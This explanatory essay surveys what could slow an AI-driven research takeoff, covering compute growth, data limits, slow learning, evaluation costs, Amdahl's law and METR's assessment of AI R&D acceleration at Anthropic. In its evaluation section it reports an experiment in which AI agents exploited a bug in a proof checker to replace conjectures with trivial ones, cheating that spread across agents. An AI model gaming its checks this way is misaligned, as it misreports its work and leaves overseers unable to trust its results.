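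Together, the algorithmic improvements can account for a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla recipe. For very small models, trained with about 10^16 calculations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware.

Measured "algorithmic progress" can therefore come from larger training runs alone. If a company trains ever larger models of the same design and compares each one with an LSTM of equal performance, its measured efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year without any new ideas, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with size. That part of the progress would stop if training runs stopped growing, so estimates of r based on the past would be too high for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips.

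A shortage of compute could also hide good ideas. Some methods might lose to existing ones in small experiments and win only in large ones, and researchers without the chips for a large test would discard them. Small experiments would have led researchers to underestimate the Transformer but not to reject it, since it was clearly better than the LSTM even at that scale.

The evidence has large gaps. The biggest model in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 350-fold figure depends heavily on the exact slope of the trend for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also covered innovations only up to 2023, so they left out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning and reasoning. The NanoGPT contest produced a 31-fold speed-up with no increase in scale. Although the contestants were optimising for a single target, their results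 are hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms barely improve unless training runs grow.

### How fast can the supply of chips grow?

Companies would almost certainly keep buying chips after digital AGI arrived, although assuming a fixed stock is useful for studying software on its own. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months, according to a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity in use at the end of a year was added during that year.

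The ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to compute. A year of normal growth in chips would raise it from 32 times the current pace to about 106 times if ρ is −0.2, and from 2 times to 6.6 times if ρ is −1. So even a severe bottleneck would loosen within a year or two if the chip supply kept growing, unless progress depends on near-frontier experiments and training runs grow as fast as the chip supply.

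At first, AI could do little to increase the supply of computing power, because most of the chips available in the first year or two of a takeoff would come from factories that companies had already planned. A company can also use only as many processors as it has fast memory, data centre space and electricity for, so cheaper chips wouldn't help if it were still waiting for a power connection.

Growth in computing power of 3.3-fold a year would also be hard to sustain for long. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, spending would have to rise 2.2-fold a year, or about 50-fold over five years. Electricity use would rise just as much if the energy needed for each calculation fell at the same rate as its price.

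AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and much faster at some, notably Anthropic, so they could keep spending more on computing power for a while. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still fund much of this spending. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic expected to spend about $9.7 billion in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors might lose patience if new models stopped earning more than old ones, and investment in AI can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. Local opposition can also block data centres that companies have the money to build.

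Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may slow when runs stop getting longer. That compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the current growth in chips, partly because developers have trained for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. On this trend, runs reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If training compute now grows 4.5-fold a year, its growth would then slow to about 3.2-fold, unless developers used more chips at once. A takeoff would probably make long runs even less attractive, because a model that took nine months to train would be badly out of date by the end.

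### What a slowdown in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will too. When the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent.

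Part of the model was checked on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were built with much the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, each doubling of compute lengthened the time horizon by roughly the same percentage. The largest models fell slightly short of this trend, which could mean that returns to compute are falling.

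Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Falling returns make the delays longer, so that AI would reach week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

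Those dates already look too late. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the period used in the forecast. This also casts doubt on the fixed link between compute and time horizons, unless the growth rate of compute more than doubled too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had predicted a milder slowdown, in which more work on algorithms would partly make up for limits on compute. It also predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

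The forecast can't be used to judge whether digital AGI could overcome a shortage of chips, because its main model assumes that researchers play no role in improving algorithms. Adding a million artificial researchers would not change the model's results. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software, and they offer the forecast only for the period before such a takeoff begins.

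## Could data, slow learning or weak evaluation slow the transition?

More chips let a company train a larger model, but a larger model needs more training data. Until recently that data was mostly text written by people, who don't produce it much faster than they used to.

### When human text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when language models would have used all the public text that people have written. In a 2024 update, they put the searchable web at about 510 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They thought only 10 to 40 per cent of web text was good enough to train on, but developers can train on the same text several times, which makes it worth perhaps three to five times as much. After these adjustments, they estimated an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

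The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the size of the whole stock in a little over four years:

10 × 2.4^4.2 ≈ 400

Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate was therefore 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. AI researchers call this limit the *data wall*.

That range has now begun, and AI progress hasn't stopped. One reason is that developers have changed what they train on. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computing power as general pre-training, and then more. Villalobos and colleagues' forecast for human text may still prove right, but progress now depends less on that text than it did when they made the forecast.

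### How much progress is really progress in data?

Researchers' measures of "algorithmic progress" include gains from better data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for a large part of this progress. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial maths problems, programs and multiple-choice questions aimed at skills that developers measure. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

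Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for AI agents to practise on. Millidge saw this as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later. He reasoned that if experts have to cover every skill in such detail, the models still lack the learning ability a real AGI would need.

He admitted that his evidence was "theoretically just vibes" and proposed an experiment: training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this experiment. The experimenters combined open model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and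 better designs cut it 3.7-fold.

The experiment supports Millidge, but its largest training runs used only 10^19 calculations, which is tiny by current standards. Small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text, so the effect may be weaker in large ones. Better designs also make large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. The gains from better data and better design seem to overlap. Changing both gave a saving of about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

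This matters for a takeoff because past gains from data may not continue. The datasets in the experiment were mostly better selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve it only so much. If estimates of r, the return to research, include such gains, they may overstate what artificial researchers could achieve later.

But AI could speed up the work of choosing data. An automated researcher can filter a dataset in a thousand ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text probably gives a one-off boost, but that the supply of data for later training could keep growing because AI systems could help design the practice tasks. Digital AGI could also, by definition, write the worked answers that companies now buy from experts. It couldn't as easily write examples of work better than any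 expert's.

### Making data that is better than the model

The simplest approach is to train a model on its own output, but this can go badly. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and others in which repeated training of this kind led to a plateau and even a decline. To see how this can happen, suppose that one document in a thousand contains some rare fact. If a model writes 1,000 documents with the same frequencies, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it:

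0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a model writes documents that leave out a fact, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can later models trained the same way. Over many rounds, the models lose more and more of what was rare in the original text.

AlphaZero also learned from its own output, but it got better. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search explored where they led. Because the search looked further ahead, it usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then taught the network to suggest that better move straight away, so the next search started from better suggestions. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in much the same way, by using a lot of computing power to produce an answer and then training the next model on it.

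A model's output can help train its successor if a separate check selects what goes into the training data. If a model solves a hard maths problem once in a hundred attempts and a proof checker picks out the correct attempt, the next model can learn from a solution that its predecessor almost never found. This works well for games, proofs and code, but much less well for a eulogy or a foreign policy, where no program can pick out the best of a hundred attempts.

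Simulation is useful when people know the rules of a system well enough to program them. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks, and more computing power can produce more of them. But a simulation is only as accurate as its rules, and Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or a complex weather system over a long period.

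The copied websites Millidge describes are examples of *reinforcement-learning environments*, in which an agent tries a task, receives a score and learns from it. They suit computer work with a definite result, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug. Someone has to build each environment and write the program that scores it, and Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. AI systems can already help build these environments, so the cost may fall a lot.

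Data from everyday use covers much messier work. Millions of people ask AI systems for help with letters, spreadsheets and personal problems, and their corrections show where the systems fall short. But a user may approve of a wrong answer, and AI companies rarely find out whether their systems' advice worked over the following months.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data could slow progress but needn't stop it, as long as companies can turn computing power into useful data. That seems right for work a computer can check. For other work, companies would still have to find a way to tell good data from bad.

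### Fast thinking and slow learning

Developers normally don't change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after releasing it. The model can use what it reads during a task, but the experience doesn't change the model. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an August 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), argues that current systems therefore reason quickly but learn slowly. A model may produce text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but acquiring a deep new skill takes weeks or months, because somebody has to create practice tasks and then train the next model.

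Automating this process would not speed it up much, according to the essay, because much of the time is spent waiting for chips to finish the training. Smaller models would train faster, but they may not be capable enough to do the research. A better learning method would solve the problem, but AI systems that learn slowly might be little better than people at inventing one. The essay concludes that superintelligence could take about two decades in the worst case, though the necessary breakthrough could come at any time.

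The training delay may matter less than the essay suggests, because a single training run can teach a model thousands of skills. The delay is most serious for skills that build on one another, because each may need another round of training.

Models can also think between training runs. At 100 times human speed, a model does almost 17 years of thinking in two months, and it can keep notes. Whether that is enough to invent a better way of learning depends on how far thinking and notes can replace practice, which nobody has measured. The essay argues that such inventions can take a long time, since researchers took, in a sense, more than 60 years to invent the transformer. A commenter replied that the transformer would have been useless on earlier computers, so most of those years are weak evidence of how hard it was to think of.

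Digital AGI must be able to learn an unfamiliar job, so a system that needs two months of training whenever the job changes arguably isn't digital AGI yet. If it isn't, slow learning would delay the start of the takeoff without slowing the takeoff itself, which might be quick once somebody had solved the problem.

Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. The main difficulty is that a network often loses old skills when it learns new ones. Genewein and colleagues say that continual learning is an open problem, but that many researchers are working on it and may solve it by extending current methods.

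Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of research on recursive self-improvement, describes a method from autumn 2026 called Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning. One part of the system does a task, another draws lessons from it, and a third decides which lessons to put in a handbook for later tasks. Training rewards the second and third parts when the handbook improves later results, so the system learns which lessons are worth recording. On tasks it hadn't seen, the system did better than the methods its developers compared it with.

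In the other project, Self-Rewriting, a model edits its own weights directly. A model with 27 billion parameters raised its score on unseen maths problems by 6.6 percentage points and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. These are early results from preprints, and neither project comes close to matching how an employee learns a new job in a few weeks. But they suggest that systems built much like today's may be able to learn during use.

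### Telling better from worse

A system that changes itself needs a way to test whether each change is an improvement. A computer can check code and proofs quickly. If each test takes one minute, one computer can grade 1,440 attempts a day. But a business strategy may take two years to succeed or fail, and luck may decide the outcome. Experts can judge the strategy sooner, but they are slower and more expensive than a computer, they disagree with one another, and they may not recognise a strategy better than any they could produce.

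Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem* and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. The problem gets harder as AI gets better at finding flaws in its tests. Even mathematical proofs are hard to evaluate if the checker is unreliable. They describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, who used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

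Evaluation can be expensive even when a reliable test exists. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much of the cost of self-improvement goes on checking. They tested agents based on two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on a sequence of 105 tasks in software projects and another of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents could improve only the material around the model, such as its instructions, tools, stored skills and control program. They recorded the result of each task before an agent could learn from it, so an agent couldn't raise its score by trying again.

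They then counted the tokens that each method used to do the tasks and to improve the agent. Within self-improvement, they separated the cost of looking for changes, writing them and verifying them, which mostly meant running the agent on completed tasks again. The table combines the results for both models and both sets of tasks, and leaves out one method that saves memories without testing them:

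| Method | Average success rate | Total tokens | Verification as a share of self-improvement tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54% | 0.93 billion | – |
| Short note | 59% | 0.95 billion | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

Verification used 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the tokens spent on self-improvement, a much-quoted range, but only about 48 to 61 per cent of all tokens, including those spent on the tasks. In one of the four combinations of model and task set, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest existing versions of the agent, compared with 182 million to do the tasks.

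The self-improvement method that used the fewest resources also did best. After every four tasks, the model revised a short note about what had gone wrong, which it read before later tasks. It saved resources by never testing whether a new note was better than the old one. But the method still needed a reliable score, because the model used the benchmark to learn which tasks it had failed.

Zhang and colleagues tried only one order of the terminal tasks and call for repeated runs, so small differences in the success rates may be luck. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost, because most of them were text that the agents read, which is usually cheaper than text they write. The study is best read as evidence about agents that adjust their own tools, and we can't infer from it what verifying a new network design would cost.

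Some of this testing time can be avoided. Huxiu describes a method called ELITE, in which a coding agent writes several improved versions of itself, compares their code and combines the useful parts, instead of running each version on a set of tasks to find the best one. ELITE raised the agent's score on a software benchmark from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. Of two methods that do test their candidates, one reached 86.7 per cent but took about nine times as long as ELITE, and the other reached 88.3 per cent but took about three times as long.

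Digital AGI would also make it easier to evaluate work at scale, because it could judge a plan or an essay as well as a capable person and do so millions of times. This might be enough for the early part of a takeoff. Judging is often easier than doing, so a human-level judge could recognise some work that is better than its own. But the judge and the system it trains would probably be similar models with similar blind spots, so training could reinforce their shared mistakes.

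Genewein and colleagues consider two ways to evaluate systems beyond human level. AI systems could set tests for one another, or developers could use open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Automatic tests can provide a lot of feedback, but nobody knows how to make a practical set of them that measures general intelligence. Scientific progress is harder to fake, but discoveries are rare, so feedback would be slow.

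### Superhuman at algorithms and ordinary elsewhere

Improvements to algorithms are unusually easy to evaluate, since the test is whether a program trains a model to the required level in fewer calculations. Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration in the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms to come before one in broad capabilities. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields is slow.

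Suppose AI researchers make training a thousand times cheaper. Their company can now train a much better programmer, because software can grade the code it writes in practice. The company can also train a larger model to negotiate treaties, but it has no more records of successful treaties than before and no quick way to score a new one, so the negotiator may improve only a little. A system this uneven would not meet DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, because large groups of human experts would still outperform it in many fields.

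It could still be extremely powerful, because the thousandfold saving might also let the company run many more copies of its human-level negotiators, lawyers and managers. But more copies would be of little use where success depends on judgement that none of them has.

Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights during use. This is plausible because a computer can measure learning speed. A researcher could put an agent into a thousand unfamiliar games, give it an hour to practise each one and score how well it then plays. An AI system good at optimisation could search for learning methods that raise the score. If the winning method also worked in offices and laboratories, it would remove much of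 the slow-learning problem and reduce the need for data. However, a method that learns games quickly might fail there, because newcomers to an office rarely get a score for their work.

### Could AI learn ideas that people never had?

Genewein and colleagues describe a more basic worry, which they call the *abstraction barrier*. Current models learn mostly from things people have written, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality that took people centuries to develop. They may be able to combine these concepts in new ways but not form new ones. If so, AI could become faster and more knowledgeable than any scientist but still be limited to human concepts.

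The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because a being with experiences must first connect symbols to the physical world. To illustrate the worry, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could derive general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

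If AI needs new concepts to become superintelligent, it may have to get them from raw observations and test them in the real world. It could propose a thousand theories in an afternoon, but a chemical reaction would still take just as long. Progress might then depend more on the speed of experiments than on the speed of computers.

In the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues counter that a large enough collective of AI systems might still become superintelligent, even if it only combined concepts that people already have. They also suggest that interactive learning, in which a system acts and observes the results, could get past the barrier directly.

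The thought experiment is weaker than it looks. A human scholar locked in a library of books from before Newton's time probably wouldn't have discovered relativity either, because people needed telescopes, clocks and two more centuries of measurements. The example shows that science needs observations, but it doesn't show that AI can't form concepts from them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying human games, although its programmers gave it the rules and a clear way to tell who had won. AI research has some of the same advantages, since a system can test a new training idea on a computer. The barrier is therefore more likely to slow AI's progress in physics and biology than its work on better AI.

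## How much AI research can AI do now, and where are people still needed?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by the company's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its software in May 2026. Anthropic's models did not start improving five times faster as a result, because writing code is only one part of AI research. When coding speeds up, researchers spend more of their time on the other parts.

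### Why the last tenth of the work matters so much

Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of the work on a project 100 times faster and leaves the rest as it was. If the project used to take 100 days, the untouched part still takes 10 days and everything else now takes 0.9 of a day:

100 ÷ (10 + 0.9) ≈ 9.2

The project runs about nine times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share runs, then:

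overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Economists call the steps that hold up the rest bottleneck tasks, and Benjamin Jones (2025) has applied the idea to AI in research.

The table understates the speed-up because the formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, when researchers can do more of the tasks that AI has made easier. Instead of thinking for a week about which of twenty designs to build, they can have an AI build all twenty, provided they have the chips to test them. But automation also creates work. If people in the 100-day project had to spend an extra five days checking what the AI had done, the speed-up would fall from 9.2 to 6.3.

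If AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the remaining tenth takes up 92 per cent of the time, and the whole project runs about 9 times faster. Doubling the speed of that tenth raises the overall speed-up to about 17. If AI took over that tenth completely and did it 100 times faster too, the whole project would run 100 times faster. Automating the last tenth would therefore bring a further elevenfold gain, more than automating the first nine-tenths did. A laboratory could see modest gains for years and then a sharp rise, until the time and chips needed for experiments limit progress. Since digital AGI could by definition do the remaining human tasks on a computer, a small speed-up today is weak evidence that it would stay small after digital AGI.

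### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most evidence about automation at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to do the study, and METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

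METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

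That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

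The result also depends on models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). With only the public models, as thezvi points out, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. This matters for a takeoff because a single jump can double one year's progress without making the next year any faster.

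METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. And the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the increase in the pace of progress to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old one without AI's help, so AI would be multiplying the speed of progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same share, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2 if the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it has tripled.

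METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but several other things could still explain it, such as a good idea that people had without AI. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people responsible for the advances and confirmed that they made them "without significant aid" from AI. METR also thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since then.

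Part of the measured acceleration could also come from people's switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's baseline period includes both reasoning models and others. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

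Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said the company would soon publish its own analysis.

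thezvi infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. METR's team also disagreed among themselves to some extent. The finding is best taken as the judgement of well-informed outsiders, supported by a benchmark trend that points the same way.

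METR was able to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a best estimate slightly under two but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

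METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Even a doubled pace of progress doesn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues had thought a self-sustaining loop unlikely when they calibrated their model earlier in the year.

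### Code, productivity and the rate of progress

Three figures from Anthropic look like measurements of the same thing and differ by a factor of six:

| Measure | Increase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8-fold | Spring 2026 with 2021–2024 |
| Productivity, as staff estimate it | About 12-fold | October 2026, with the best internal model and without AI |
| Rate of improvement on benchmarks | 1.9-fold | The year to October 2026 with the period before |

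The amount of code written is the easiest to count, but it is the least direct measure of AI progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output increases when they produce eight times as much code. Every standard economic model he tried gave more than a twofold increase, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a large one, since an AI system can easily write fifty lines where a person would write ten.

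A simple model shows why output grows much less than the amount of code. Suppose researchers can partly make up for a shortage of thinking time by writing and running more code, with diminishing returns. If code has a weight of one third in their output, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If code has a weight of one half, output rises 2.8-fold.

The staff estimates are harder to believe. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated an average gain of about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By Amdahl's law, a person can become twelve times as productive only if the tasks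 AI doesn't speed up took less than a twelfth of their original working time. In an eight-hour day, all meetings, decisions and waiting for results would have to fit into less than 40 minutes. Staff may instead be counting extra work they would never have bothered to do by hand, which has some value, but less than the work they would have done anyway.

METR called the October polls very weak evidence, because they were informal votes on the messaging service Slack that took employees little effort. In May 2026, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company was using to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) wrote that the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

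People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

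When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

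Even a reliable productivity figure would overstate the effect on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress.

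We can put rough numbers on those steps. Suppose engineering has four-fifths of the weight within labour and labour has half the weight in algorithmic progress. Algorithms then improve 1.6^(0.8 × 0.5), or 1.21, times as fast. If they account for three-quarters of all progress and the rest continues as before, the total is:

0.75 × 1.21 + 0.25 ≈ 1.16

With the same illustrative weights, a fourfold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress about 1.6 times faster, and a twelvefold one about 2.3 times faster. The twelvefold figure is therefore compatible with METR's estimate that AI doubles the pace of progress, and METR itself thought the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling. But the agreement is loose, because a true productivity gain of about sixfold would fit METR's estimate just as well.

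### How much does AI do by itself?

The laboratories also try to measure how much research AI does without step-by-step help. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check.

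If the 26 per cent were a share of research time, and Claude did that work instantly while the rest stayed the same, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). That is less than METR's estimate of AI's effect, so AI must also be speeding up work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

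In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. They also had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

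The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to running coding systems has risen 100-fold. This measures how heavily the company uses AI labour, not what that labour finds, although some people take it as a sign of the same trend. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, those results are a useful check on the benchmark trend at Anthropic, because real tasks include the vague goals and awkward details that benchmarks usually leave out. But they come from a different company, so both trends could be real.

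Models haven't improved steadily on Anthropic's internal test of how well they can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An unreleased model called Model 2 then scored 62.8 per cent.

### Research taste

Researchers use *taste* to mean the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, which experiment to run next and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them at choosing goals. Similarly, McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

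Research taste, the ability to pick ideas that will work, matters more as ideas become easier to implement. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, a researcher whose ideas work one time in five will make 20 discoveries, while one whose ideas work one time in twenty will make five. Faster coding doesn't close that gap, because both researchers are already using all the chips. An AI with poor taste could compensate by running more experiments where each costs almost nothing, as in optimising a small program, but not where each costs a million dollars.

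The best evidence that AI's taste is improving comes from a comparison of single decisions. Anthropic took points in research sessions and compared the next step a model proposed with the one a person had chosen. In November 2025, its best model had the better proposal 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. By April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent, as gentic.news reports. But in each session a person had already chosen the question and brought the work to the point of decision. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models can choose which projects to start, and taste could remain a bottleneck there even if models keep getting better at choosing next steps.

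Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

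Two papers are a very small sample. The original authors had also spent months with their own answers and might have judged a different approach harshly even if a human colleague had taken it. Both companies have since released stronger models. The study is still informative because it shows that the agents could do the work of a research project without producing research that experts in that exact question thought worth accepting.

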